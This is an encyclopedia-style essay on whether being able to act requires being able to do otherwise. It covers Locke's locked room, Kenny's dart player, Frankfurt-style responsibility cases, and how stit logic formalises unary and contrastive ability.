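# Does being able to act require being able to do otherwise? Unary and contrastive accounts of ability

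## What is an ability, and when does it come with an alternative?

An ability is a power that relates an agent to an action it can perform, such as swimming, speaking French or leaving a room. Philosophers disagree about whether having an ability requires having an alternative. On a unary account, an ability concerns only one action, so the fact that a woman can swim implies nothing about what else she can do. On a contrastive account, she can swim only if some alternative is also open to her, even if that is just staying on the shore. Neither label is established, and the literature discusses the difference under several older pairs of terms, including one-way and two-way powers. The difference matters for what counts as an action and when people deserve blame, and it also arises for artificial systems that acquire their behaviour through training.

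### Locke's locked room

In *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, first published in 1689, the English philosopher John Locke gave an example that writers on the subject still discuss. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has longed to see and speak with. The man wakes, is glad of the company and stays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom*, he neither knows nor believes that he is unable to leave, so he can decide against leaving as though it were an option.

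Locke thought it evident that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, since he could not go if he chose to. On his account, people act voluntarily when the act follows the order or preference of their own mind. Liberty is the power to do the act or to forbear from it, whichever the mind prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* states this as two conditions. A person is free with respect to an action if she has the power to do it should she will to do it, and the power to forbear from it should she will to forbear.

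The man in the room has the power to stay if he wills to stay, but not the power to leave if he wills to leave. If someone quietly unlocks the door, he gains the second power but goes on sitting in the same chair for the same reasons. An observer could not tell from his conduct or his state of mind whether the door was locked.

A person can also have liberty without acting voluntarily. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a parent lets a four-year-old daughter raise the parent's arm. The movement is not voluntary, since no volition of the parent's causes it. Yet the parent is free with respect to it, because the parent has the power to raise the arm or keep it down. In Locke's vocabulary, "voluntary" is the unary notion, because it depends only on how the act came about, and "at liberty" is the contrastive one.

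### Ability, opportunity and refraining

Whether the man could have done anything else depends on what sort of ability is in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), in its 2025 revision, restricts the word to an agent's powers to perform actions. A glass is disposed to break, but it has no abilities because it is not an agent. A person's power to speak French is an ability, but the power to understand French is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically something one does.

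The entry divides abilities, so defined, into general and specific, using the example of two tennis players. One stands at the service line with a ball and a racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving. She has the specific ability to serve. The other has had the same training but is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the opportunity. Philosophers disagree about which kind of ability explains the other. Some hold that a specific ability is a general ability plus a further condition, such as an opportunity. Others hold that to have a general ability is just to have specific abilities across a range of circumstances.

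Locke's man has the general ability to leave rooms, since his legs work and he knows how doors open. But he lacks the specific ability to leave this room now, because the door is locked. So "he could have left" is true on one reading and false on the other, and two people who argue over it may not be contradicting each other. Anyone who claims that ability, action or blame requires an alternative therefore needs to say which kind of ability the alternative involves. If the general kind is enough, the man still has an alternative when the door is locked.

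Refraining is more than not doing something. A dinner guest who sees the last slice of cake and leaves it for the others refrains from eating it, whereas a guest who never knew about the cake merely does not eat it. Refraining is an exercise of agency, and only someone who could have done the thing can refrain from it. Locke's man stays willingly, but by that standard he does not refrain from leaving, because he could not have left.

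Interpreters disagree about what Locke means by "forbear". Some take his forbearances to be voluntary omissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Locke argues for a thinner reading, on which to forbear from running is simply not to run, since Locke allows that some forbearances are involuntary. On that reading the man forbears from leaving, and so would a man who slept through the whole visit. The stricter notion of voluntary omission is more useful for the dispute about alternatives, because the contrastive side wants an alternative that the agent could take, and a sleeper's stillness is not an alternative of that kind.

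### Four claims about one man

People who say that an agent "can do" something may be making any of four claims. In the table, S is an agent, and A and B are actions. A is staying in the room in every row except the last. The verdicts concern specific ability.

| Claim | Door locked | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| (1) S can do A. | True | True |
| (2) S can do A, and S can also refrain from A. | False | True |
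| (3) S has one power to do A or refrain. | False | True, if people have such powers at all |
| (4) S can do A rather than B, relative to a contrast set. | False for staying rather than leaving; true for talking rather than sitting silent | True for both |

In one sense of "can", it is trivial that the man can stay, given that he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities reports Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. In the simple sense, agents are able to do whatever they in fact do, so a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it. Intentional ability requires some control over the result, and a few commentators on Locke have doubted that the man has any. They argue that the door would have kept him in whatever he willed, so his willing to stay does not cause him to stay, or is at best one of two sufficient causes. The usual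 reply is that an outcome with two sufficient causes still has both of them. A stronger reply is that the lock would keep him in only if somebody tried the handle, and nobody does. The man stays because he enjoys the conversation, and it seems fair to count staying as something he does.

But he cannot refrain from staying, because that would mean leaving. "He can leave" is not shorthand for "if he willed to leave, he would be out of the room". The Locke entry has a counterexample to that kind of translation. Chains prevent a person from raising his arm, but a bystander would break the chains and raise the arm for him the moment he willed it to rise. The "if" sentence is true, but he lacks the power to raise his arm. Similarly, a guard outside Locke's room could be ready to carry the man out as soon as he wished to go. The man would get out if he wished to, but by the guard's power and not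 his own.

Someone may have a power to stay and a power to refrain from staying without having one power to do either. The *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on the subject defines a two-way power as a single, unified power to do something or its opposite, as when it is up to someone whether to raise her arm. A woman who finds herself humming over the washing-up has the power to hum and the power to keep quiet, but she did not choose humming over silence. A singer who decides to come in on the beat also has both powers, so having both is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The word "one" in the third claim marks the difference. Commentators call Locke's liberty two-way, but on the encyclopedia's reading it is a combination of two conditional powers, and so belongs with the second claim. With the door locked, the man has neither the pair of powers nor the single power with respect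 to leaving the room.

The fourth claim adds a contrast set, the set of alternatives against which someone assesses "this rather than that". Locke's man cannot stay rather than leave, but he can talk rather than sit silent, and take the chair by the window rather than the one by the fire. So it is false that he can do nothing else. Whether his conduct has an alternative depends on how finely one describes it, since it has none when described as staying in the room but many when described as sitting by the window and talking. The second claim is the special case in which the contrast set contains only the action and refraining from it.

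Unary and contrastive theorists of ability can both use all four claims. They disagree about whether the bare claim "S can do A" is complete. A unary theorist says that it is, so the man can stay, and his inability to leave is a further fact about him. A contrastive theorist says that the bare claim is true only when one of the richer claims is also true. If the relevant contrast is with leaving, this has the awkward result that the man lacks the specific ability to stay even while he is willingly staying. The contrastive theorist can soften this result by saying that the man keeps the general ability, or that the relevant contrast is a different one. Either reply gives up the idea that the locked door makes the difference to whether he can stay.

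### Does ability, action or responsibility require an alternative?

Someone can hold a unary account of ability and a contrastive account of something else. We can ask whether an alternative is required for having an ability, for acting, or for being morally responsible, and an argument that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

The literature on action distinguishes one-way from two-way powers. A one-way power is exercised whenever the right conditions are in place, as when a fragile glass breaks on being struck. Alvarez, in *Agency and Two-way Powers* (2013), characterises human agency as a two-way causal power, so her account of acting is contrastive. A philosopher who agrees with her can say either that the staying of Locke's man is not an action, or that it is one because he had some alternative short of leaving, such as getting up and trying the door. Neither answer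 requires a view about blame, or the claim that every ability, even an unused one, includes an alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states the principle as a necessary condition: a person is morally responsible for an act only if another course was open to her. The entry traces the principle's appeal to ordinary excuses such as "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice", which are usually good excuses when people offer them. Locke's man is a harder case, because the obstacle that would have stopped him played no part in what he did. If he had promised to be home by dark, "the door was locked" would sound odd as an excuse, since he never thought of going home.

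Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, treats Locke's room as the prototype of the stories that Harry Frankfurt used against the principle in 1969. In those stories, an unused backup would have ensured the act. Fischer calls the unary side guidance control, which need not involve any alternative, and the contrastive side regulative control, which does. Frankfurt's parallel terms are acting freely and freedom to do otherwise.

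Whether a person is responsible also depends on what they are supposed to be responsible for. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses a case that Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1991. John, walking along a beach, sees a child in trouble in the water, decides not to try to save him and walks on. Unknown to John, the child was about to drown and did so one second later, before any rescuer could have reached him. These facts suggest that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may well be responsible for deciding not to try. The man who had promised to be home is in a similar position. He could not have kept the promise, but he could have decided to keep it and gone to the door. A defender of the principle can therefore blame him for his decision but excuse him for failing to leave, because only the decision had an alternative.

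Philosophers also divide theories of free will into source theories, which focus on whether the action really came from the agent, and leeway theories, which focus on whether the agent had room to do otherwise. In *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, Steward (2021) argues that having leeway is part of being the source of an action, so a theory cannot keep the source requirement and drop leeway. If she is right, the notion of a source involves an alternative, even though it looks unary.

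Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave exactly one possible future, makes all three questions more pressing. A locked door removes one option for one man for one evening, whereas familiar arguments purport to show that determinism would remove every option but the actual one, for everybody, all the time. Whether they succeed is a separate dispute, since a philosopher may think both that blame requires alternatives and that determinism leaves them intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities states the conclusion of those arguments with a qualification, that nobody would have the ability to do anything, except perhaps what she actually does. A unary account of ability can keep that exception. But on a contrastive account that requires a specific ability to do something else, if the arguments succeed, people in a deterministic world lack even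 the ability to do what they are doing.

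## Does "can do it" already imply "can avoid doing it"?

Almost anyone can blink at some point in the next hour, but almost nobody can go the whole hour without blinking. So people seem to be able to do something that they can't refrain from doing. A contrastive theorist of ability can reply that at any given moment most people can either blink or hold the blink back, and that perhaps they can blink in the next hour only because it contains such moments. Whether "S can do A" entails "S can refrain from A" depends on what makes such sentences true, and the entailment doesn't hold on any of the leading philosophical accounts.

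### The possibility analysis and Kenny's dart player

On the possibility analysis, S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one relevant possible world. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the relevant ones keep certain facts about the agent and her circumstances as they are. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, gives the example of a bird called Flo. If Flo is a penguin, she flies in no world that keeps her body as it is, so she cannot fly. If she is an unhindered swallow, she flies in at least one such world, so she can. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, says the analysis handles general and specific ability neatly. A dancer with a broken leg has the general ability to dance because she dances in some of the worlds that keep only her training fixed, but she lacks the specific ability because she dances in none that also keep the broken leg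 fixed.

This analysis is unary because one relevant world in which S does A is enough for S to be able to do A, even if S does A in all the others too. If we hold the lock on Locke's door fixed, the man is in the room in every relevant world, so he can stay but cannot leave. A world in which S does not do A also doesn't show that S can refrain from A. In some worlds, the man says nothing to his visitor because he has fainted, which doesn't count as refraining from speaking.

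The best-known objection to the analysis concerns control. The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised it in 1976 with the example of a dart player. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of her throws hit the board, with 48% landing in the top half and 47% in the bottom half, whichever half she aims at. She can hit the board, and since any dart on the board is in one half or the other, she can hit the top or the bottom. But it seems wrong to say that she can hit the top, and equally wrong to say that she can hit the bottom. Whichever half she tried to hit, she would miss it more often than she hit it.

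The possibility analysis cannot account for this pattern. If she hits the top or the bottom in some relevant world, then in that world she hits one of them, and so she can hit that one. Since there are worlds of both kinds, she can hit either. In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio reaches Kenny's verdicts about Clem, a player who reliably hits the board but cannot control which section she hits. Jaster strengthens the objection by shrinking the target. A board 45 centimetres across has an area of about 160,000 square millimetres. If the dart player's hits were spread evenly, her chance of hitting any particular square millimetre would be about six in a million, yet on the possibility analysis she can hit each one.

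Kenny also denied that doing something shows that one can do it. He was never sure whether "seize" has "ei" or "ie", so he guessed and was right half the time. When he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly, but he still could not spell it. Jaster adds that abilities come in degrees. She compares two meteorologists, one who forecasts 99% of weather conditions correctly and another who forecasts only 55% correctly. Each gets the weather right in some relevant world, so on the possibility analysis they are equally able.

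Santorio keeps the possibility analysis but adds a presupposition that, in every relevant world where S does A, some state of S is causally sufficient for A, given favourable background circumstances. For example, an expert's intention to throw produces the right movement, which produces the hit as long as nobody jogs her arm. No state of Clem's is sufficient in this way for hitting the top half, so on Santorio's account "Clem can hit the top" is neither true nor false. The presupposition adds a requirement of control over the action, but the ability is still unary because the presupposition concerns only the worlds in which S does A.

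Having an alternative also does not give the dart player the ability to hit the top of the board at will. She can easily refrain from throwing, for example by putting the dart back in its case, but she still lacks that ability.

One of Kenny's views does point in a contrastive direction. According to Jaster, he held that nobody has the ability to bring about a necessity. A president may be able to destroy Moscow and able not to, but he is not able to bring it about that he either destroys it or does not, because that is true whatever he does. Someone could extend the idea to anything that is bound to happen, and then Locke's man would be unable to bring it about that he is in the room. This goes well beyond Kenny's example, and it would still require only that A might not have happened, which is weaker than requiring that the agent could refrain. If the door might have blown open and a gust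 swept the man out, his staying was not bound to happen, but he could still have lacked the power to refrain from it.

### Trying and succeeding

On the conditional analysis, which many philosophers have used to defend free will against determinism, S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. This leaves open whether S would succeed in refraining from A if S tried to refrain. For example, someone who tries to blink within the next hour will blink, but so will someone who tries not to. Neither conditional implies the other, so Hume's definition of liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on abilities, needs both parts, that we can stay at rest if we choose to and that we can move if we choose to.

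The conditional analysis can also credit people with alternatives that they lack. The encyclopedia entry reports a 1968 example from Keith Lehrer, in which a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets is offered a bowl of them. He is unable to take one because he cannot choose to, but if he had chosen to, he would have taken it. On the conditional analysis, he can therefore take a sweet, so he seems to be refraining when he leaves them in the bowl.

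In 2017 Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan proposed a version that avoids this result. On their account, S can do A if some action B is practically available to her and she would do A if she tried to do B. B need not be A. Mandelkern describes a skilled dart player, Mirabel, who unknowingly sees left and right reversed. She can hit the left side of the board, because she would hit it if she tried to hit the right. Taking a red sweet is not practically available to Lehrer's man, so he cannot take one.

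Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, explain how this account also covers compulsion. S cannot but do A if S would do A whichever available action she tried. Suppose a woman has only two available actions, relaxing her eyelids and straining to keep them open, and either would end in a blink within the hour. She can blink, because at least one available action would lead to it, and she cannot but blink, because both would. Being able to do something therefore does not imply being able to refrain from it. Insisting that there are always at least two practically available actions would not help a contrastive theorist, because the woman has two.

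Kearl and Wallace's own objection is that the account takes some ability for granted. It relies on the idea of an agent who can perform basic actions, such as raising an arm, which is part of what a theory of ability should explain. If they are right, the account may correctly sort true sentences from false ones without telling us what an ability is. Its distinction between "can" and "can refrain" would still hold as a claim about those sentences.

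Jaster replaces the single conditional with a rate of success. In the simple version of her view, S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the agent's track record, which counts only actual attempts and is only evidence about possible ones.

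The dart player fits this view. If the percentages stand for modal success rates, her rate is 95% when she intends to hit the board, 48% when she intends to hit the top half and 47% when she intends to hit the bottom half. With a threshold of 80%, she can hit the board but neither half, as Kenny thought. The threshold varies with the conversation, and Jaster allows that in some contexts we might count a player who hits the bull's-eye once in a hundred throws as able to hit it.

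The rate for A is calculated only from situations in which the agent intends to do A, not from those in which she intends to refrain. The rate for blinking within the hour is close to 100%, while the rate for refraining is close to zero. Jaster's view is therefore as unary as the possibility analysis, although it requires much more of the agent.

### Maier's options

John Maier's book *Options and Agency* looks more promising for the contrastive side, because it starts from the fact that agents have several things they could do at every stage of their lives. *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier* (Kikkert and Vetter 2024) describes an option, in Maier's sense, as a relation between an agent and a type of act, familiar to anyone who has deliberated about what to do. Maier holds that nothing more basic explains options, and he uses them to explain abilities. On his view, to say that someone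 is able to do something is to say that she has an option or a certain pattern of options.

Two principles govern options on Maier's account. If doing A is an option for S, then it is possible that S does A. If S did A, then doing A was an option for S. According to Kikkert and Vetter, Maier thinks these are the only principles, and neither rules out an agent with just one option. His view that agents normally have several options comes from his picture of what an agent's life is like. So when Maier says that someone can do A, he makes a unary claim, even though he thinks that people who can do A normally have other options too. Free agency, which for him consists in having options one does not take, is contrastive.

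Kikkert and Vetter find a tension between the two principles and Maier's treatment of the dartboard. Maier agrees with Kenny that someone can have the option of hitting the board without having the option of hitting any particular point on it. But when she hits the board, her dart lands on a particular point, and by the second principle hitting that point was an option for her all along. So it counts as an option in hindsight, even though it wasn't one when she was deciding what to do. The same tension affects alternatives. If luck can turn an act into an option after the event, we need to know whether an agent's supposed alternatives were things she could have decided on or only things that might have come about.

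### Neither red nor black

Kenny's example shows that an agent may lack control over each of two outcomes even when one of them is bound to occur. As Mandelkern notes, Loets and Zakkou use cases of this kind to show that the idea that ability requires control conflicts with a common assumption about "must". This assumption, Agentive Duality, is that S must do A if and only if S cannot avoid doing A. In the logic of possibility and necessity, something is necessary just when its opposite is not possible, and logicians call such notions duals. "Can" and "must" seem to be related in the same way when we talk about agents. For example, a man who cannot avoid laughing has to laugh.

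Suppose Ada is a gambling addict who is unable to turn down any card game. Someone challenges her to draw a red card from a shuffled pack that is half red and half black.

1. Ability requires control.
2. Ada does not control the colour of the card. So she cannot draw red, and she cannot draw black.
3. She does not control whether she avoids red either, because she is bound to draw and chance decides the colour. So she cannot avoid drawing red, and for the same reason she cannot avoid drawing black.
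4. By Agentive Duality, she must draw red and she must draw black.

Both conclusions are false, and they are incompatible. The argument does not depend on the card example, where one might object that Ada can draw red because she can draw this card and it happens to be red. It works equally well with a poor dart player who cannot resist a challenge to hit a red tile but is unable to hit any tile she picks out. It also works with a man in a coma. If he controls neither leaving his room nor staying in it, he can do neither and avoid neither, so by duality he must leave.

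So either ability does not require control, or "can" and "must" are not duals. Someone who wants to keep the control requirement can instead define "must" so that S must do A if and only if S can do A and cannot avoid doing A. Since Ada cannot draw red, it no longer follows that she must draw red.

The new definition creates a problem for a contrastive account of ability. If "S can do A" entails "S can refrain from A", the two halves of the definition contradict each other, and nobody is ever compelled to do anything. Going back to Agentive Duality does not help, because a kleptomaniac who cannot avoid stealing would then have to steal, yet on the contrastive account he would be unable to steal. A contrastive theorist could reply that compulsive stealing is not fully an action, or that the kleptomaniac has only the general ability to steal. But we ordinarily think that he steals, that he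 is able to steal and that he cannot help it, and a unary account of ability is consistent with all three.

### The chance that Susie can

Mandelkern would reject the first step of the argument about Ada. He used to find it natural that ability requires control, but he changed his mind because of how people judge chances. Susie, a small child, hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws. If there is an even chance that she will throw a dart at three o'clock, the chance that she will hit the bull's-eye is 0.05%. Mandelkern puts the chance that she will be able to hit it at 0.1%, which is the chance that she would succeed if she tried. If ability required control, the chance that she will be able to hit it should be zero, because we are certain that she has no control over hitting it.

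His other examples follow the same pattern. Ginger makes 10% of her basketball free throws, and there is a 50% chance that she will take this one. The chance that she can make the shot seems to be 10%, although the chance that she will make it is only 5%. Mandelkern concludes that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it, however lucky the success.

On this view, Kenny was wrong to think that his player can hit neither half of the board. It may be true that she can hit the top, but we should not say so, because we do not know that she would. Given the figures above, and provided that she might aim there, there is a 48% chance that she can hit the top on this throw.

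Mandelkern reports that these judgements match his informal polling, which is a modest basis for overturning a widespread view. He also reports that some people who agree about Susie have no clear intuition about Kenny's cases. On the other side, Santorio finds it odd to say that if Maria's next dart hits the target by pure luck, then she is able to hit it with that dart. This would be a truth of logic if lucky success were enough for ability, and Mandelkern is inclined to accept that it is a truth of logic.

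A defender of control could say that people who answer "0.1%" are using "able" in Mele's simple sense, in which anyone who does something is able to do it. She would have to explain why people understand the word that way when they estimate a chance, but not when Susie says she is able to hit the bull's-eye. The judgements make it hard to hold that every specific ability requires control. They matter less for general ability, since Mandelkern grants that being generally able to do something may well involve control.

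Whether ability requires control makes no difference to whether "can" implies "can refrain". Susie's chance of being able to hit the bull's-eye is one in a thousand, and her chance of being able to keep hold of the dart is close to one. On either view of ability, neither figure follows from the other.

### Control over one act and access to another

Control over A and access to something other than A are different requirements, and an agent can meet either without the other. The table applies both requirements to a player trying to hit the top half of a dartboard.

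| | She can hold back the throw | She cannot hold back the throw |
|---|---|---|
| She hits the top reliably | An expert at practice | An expert who cannot resist a dare |
| She hits the top only by luck | Kenny's player | Kenny's player, if she cannot resist a dare |

Coaching would improve the aim of the player who cannot resist a dare without helping her resist. Curing her compulsion would let her put the dart down but wouldn't make her throws more accurate. The word "control" can hide this difference because philosophers use it not only for this kind of accuracy but also for having an alternative, as in Fischer's term "regulative control."

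Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, distinguishes two dimensions of reliability, neither of which is defined in terms of an alternative act. An agent has local control over an act if she could perform it in such a way that she would also succeed in all scenarios that differ only slightly. An act is globally available to her to the extent that it is open to her across a wide variety of circumstances. A learner driver may have full local control over parking on a quiet street, though parking is not open to her in most other places. Rolling a number below six with a fair die is globally available to everybody, since the odds are good almost anywhere, but nobody has local control over it.

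Kikkert requires success in all the nearest scenarios, not just most of them, because small risks of failure add up. If a translator exercises her ability to translate each sentence of a text, it should follow that she exercises her ability to translate the whole text. But if she had a 1% risk of error in each of 100 sentences, and the errors were independent, her chance of getting the whole text right would be about 37%. A correct translation would then owe a good deal to luck. The dart player misses the board on 5% of her throws. If those misses are scattered among the nearest scenarios, Kikkert's standard implies that she lacks local control even over hitting the board, although her success rate is high enough for Jaster.

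Much depends on which scenarios count as near. In a case that Kikkert adapts from Duncan Pritchard, the archer Artemis hits a practice target without knowing that her brother Apollo has bewitched all the others, so that any arrow aimed at them would bounce off. She could easily have failed. Kikkert answers that the relevant scenarios must be at least as normal for the task as the actual one. On this view, Artemis has exercised her ability to hit targets, though not an ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings. The spell prevents her from hitting the other targets but does not reduce her control over the shot she made.

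Both of Kikkert's dimensions concern the same act. An agent could have perfect local control over an act that was open to her in every circumstance, and this would not settle whether she could ever refrain from it. A contrastive theorist can still use the dimensions, because the alternative is also an act or a refraining, which can be more or less within the agent's control.

### How strong must the alternative be?

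If free will requires an ability to do otherwise, how reliable does that ability have to be? Peter van Inwagen, a leading defender of the requirement, explains the relevant sense of "able" in terms of promising. A promise is defective if the person making it does not believe that she is able to keep it. This holds for both general and specific ability, so van Inwagen chooses the strongest sense of "able" for which it holds. Kittle (2021) sets out and criticises this proposal in *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of ‘Able’*.

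Kittle doubts that there is a strongest sense. Suppose Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Being able to do it with one kind of music does not entail being able to do it with the other. Playing both at once makes a new kind of noise, and someone who could memorise the cards through that might be unable to do so with either kind alone. If the senses of "able" include opportunities like these, as they must when the subject is free will, some senses are neither stronger nor weaker than others.

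Kittle's second objection is that van Inwagen sets the standard too high for the act itself. In the example, Ron is in hospital, partly paralysed after an attack by his enemy. When he tries to move his arm, he succeeds about 10% of the time, by chance, and he has about a 4% chance of striking and killing someone who leans over him. When the enemy comes to taunt him, Ron tries to kill him with a blow and, to his own surprise, succeeds. Ron could not have promised to do this, but Kittle holds that he is responsible for the killing and so was able to kill in whatever sense free will requires.

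Mele had already questioned the promise standard in 2003. An agent who succeeds 98% of the time may not be in a position to promise success if her failures come from tiny spasms or stray nerve signals, but this does not obviously make her less free. He conjectured that an agent never needs a stronger ability to do the alternative than she needs to do the act itself. If so, an ability to refrain that worked 4% of the time would be enough in Ron's case.

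Kittle thinks that this is far too little. He argues that a person deserves blame for an act only if they could have made sure of being blameless, which requires a very reliable ability to refrain. Ron has that ability, since he need only lie still. If his arm lashed out 96% of the time when he tried to hold it back, he would have had little chance of avoiding the killing. Anyone who thinks that blame requires no alternative will reject Kittle's premise, and he does not say how reliable the ability must be. But if blame does require an alternative, Ron's case is a good reason to set separate standards for acting and refraining. Kittle also draws the unusual conclusion that, if something is up to us only when we can do it reliably, it was not up to Ron whether he killed his enemy, although it was up to him whether he refrained.

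## How do logics of action write the two accounts?

Logicians who study action can write most of the claims in this dispute as formulas and check which claims imply which others. A prominent system is stit logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that". Its basic sentences relate an agent to a result rather than an act, so "Anna lights the lamp" becomes "Anna sees to it that the lamp is on". Such sentences have a unary version and a contrastive one. The formulas also show that "she could have done otherwise" is ambiguous, which matters whenever a result depends on more than one person.

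### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic represents time as a tree. Each point on the tree is a moment, with a single past and possibly several futures. A history is one complete path through the tree, representing one way the whole course of events could go. Many histories can pass through the same moment.

Agents act by narrowing down the histories. Each of an agent's choices at a moment is a group of histories that pass through that moment, and each of those histories belongs to exactly one choice. If Anna stands up, she rules out every history in which she stays seated. She doesn't settle whether it rains tomorrow, because her choice still contains histories in which it rains and histories in which it stays dry.

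In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) sets out the two standard conditions on choices. The first is that nobody can choose between histories that have not yet divided, so two histories that still run together at some later moment belong to the same choice now. The second is that agents are independent, so every combination of their simultaneous choices is possible. According to *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007), independence was not part of the operator that Brian Chellas proposed in 1969, although the modern operator bears his name. A choice in this sense need not be conscious, so someone who raises an arm without thinking has still made one.

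### Two operators and one lamp

The formulas use a few symbols. The letter φ stands for any statement, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". □φ means that φ is settled, or true on every history through the present moment. ◇φ means that φ is true on at least one of them. If α is an agent, the two operators are:

- Chellas operator: [α]φ is true if and only if φ holds on every history in the choice that α actually makes.
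- Deliberative operator: [α]ᵈφ is true if and only if [α]φ ∧ ◇¬φ, so that α's choice guarantees φ and φ was not settled.

The Chellas operator is unary because it depends only on the histories inside the agent's actual choice. The deliberative operator keeps the Chellas condition as its positive condition and adds a negative condition, ◇¬φ, which requires φ to be false on some history outside that choice. Franz von Kutschera (1986) and John Horty (1989) introduced the deliberative operator independently. In *The deliberative stit* (1995), Belnap and Horty studied it as an account of action, omission, ability and obligation. The name comes from Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about what could be otherwise, and does not imply that the agent acts deliberately.

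Suppose Anna and Ben each control a lever connected to the same lamp. Anna pulls hers left or right while Ben pulls his up or down, and neither can see what the other is doing. There are four histories, one for each combination.

| | Ben pulls up | Ben pulls down |
|---|---|---|
| Anna pulls left | Lamp on | Lamp on |
| Anna pulls right | Lamp on | Lamp off |

If Anna pulls left, the lamp is on whatever Ben does, so the Chellas operator holds of Anna and "the lamp is on". The deliberative operator holds too, because the lamp is off on the history where she pulls right and Ben pulls down. But Anna had no choice that would have guaranteed that the lamp was off, since the outcome of pulling right depends on Ben. The formula ◇[α]¬φ is true only if at least one of her choices contains only histories where the lamp is off, so it is false here.

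A theory can therefore impose no negative condition, require that φ was not settled, or require that the agent could have prevented φ. Each of these three grades of alternative implies the ones before it, and the lamp case illustrates all three. The table assumes that Anna pulls left.

| φ | Anna's choice guarantees φ: [α]φ | φ was not settled: ◇¬φ | Anna could have prevented φ: ◇[α]¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|
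| Anna's lever is on the left | True | True | True |
| The lamp is on | True | True | False |
| The lamp is on or off | True | False | False |

The last row looks odd because, on the Chellas operator, Anna sees to it that the lamp is on or off. The operator requires only that a statement be true on every history in her choice, and "the lamp is on or off" is a tautology, true on all four histories. Ben and everyone else in the model also see to it, since whatever is settled is true throughout everybody's choice. The deliberative operator avoids this because it also requires that the statement be false on some history, which a tautology cannot be.

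Locke's man in the locked room is in the same position. His being in the room is settled, so by the Chellas operator he sees to it that the man is there, and so do his visitor and a stranger asleep upstairs. The operator is unary in form, but a unary theorist should want more, because [α]φ doesn't represent why φ came about. Fischer's guidance control adds a condition on how the agent actually produced the act. By the deliberative operator, the man does not see to it that he is in the room, although he can see to it that he is sitting by the window.

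The deliberative operator also has an awkward feature, which is that an agent can see to something without seeing to everything that follows from it. Anna sees to it that the lamp is on, but she does not see to it that the lamp is on or off, even though the first logically implies the second. With the Chellas operator, an agent sees to everything that follows from what she sees to. Logicians can translate between the two operators because [α]φ is equivalent to "[α]ᵈφ or □φ", and the choice between them is partly a matter of convenience.

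Stit logic represents acting as selecting among histories, so neither operator is neutral about determinism. If only one history passed through a moment, everything true there would be settled. The Chellas operator would then imply that every agent sees to everything that happens, while the deliberative operator would imply that no agent sees to anything. Both results follow from how the logic represents choice, so neither is evidence about what people could do in a deterministic world.

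### Ability as a guaranteed result

In stit logic, an agent is able to see to it that φ when ◇[α]φ is true, meaning that she has a choice such that φ holds in every history in that choice. This is stronger than ◇φ, which requires φ to hold in at least one history, and Ramírez Abarca notes that the difference protects the formula from Kenny's objections to treating ability as a kind of possibility. The dart player's throw at the top half of the board is a single choice. It contains some histories in which the dart lands in the top half and others in which it lands in the bottom half, so she has no choice that guarantees either.

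However, under this formula she also lacks the ability to hit the board. She sometimes misses, so each of her choices contains some histories in which she misses. She has this ability on Jaster's account, but stit ability requires certain success, no matter how often she hits the board. By most ordinary standards, people can do many things that they lack the stit ability to do.

In another respect, stit ability is too easy to have. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) discusses a puzzle of Horty's in which a coin lies hidden on a table and a gambler wins €10 by betting correctly on which side is up. One of the two bets is certain to win, so the gambler has a choice that guarantees winning, but she does not know which it is. An operator K for knowledge lets us state what she lacks. If φ means that she wins, ◇[α]φ is true, but ◇K[α]φ is false, because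 she has no choice by which she would knowingly see to it that she wins. Kenny's speller, who guessed his way to "seize", was in the same situation.

Neither point bears on alternatives. The basic formula for ability, ◇[α]φ, is unary like the Chellas operator inside it, since it is true of Anna even when φ is "the lamp is on or off". To require an alternative, a contrastive theorist has to replace the Chellas operator with the deliberative one, giving ◇[α]ᵈφ, or add a separate condition.

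### Refraining and preventing

Refraining is more than not doing something, so stit logicians describe it as a kind of doing, in which an agent sees to it that she does not see to it that φ. With the Chellas operator, this is [α]¬[α]φ. The formula is too weak, because it counts every failure to fly to the moon as an act. Whether Anna's choice guarantees φ is the same on every history in that choice, so if it does not guarantee φ, she automatically sees to it that she does not see to it that φ.

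Horty, following Georg Henrik von Wright, adds that the agent must have been able to do the thing, so Anna refrains from seeing to it that φ if and only if she does not see to it that φ but could have (¬[α]φ ∧ ◇[α]φ). The deliberative operator gives the same result without this addition. If Anna deliberatively sees to it that she does not deliberatively see to it that φ, the negative condition already requires that she could have deliberatively seen to it that φ. But the formula does not represent what the agent knew, so the dinner guest who never knew about the cake counts as refraining from eating it if he could have reached it.

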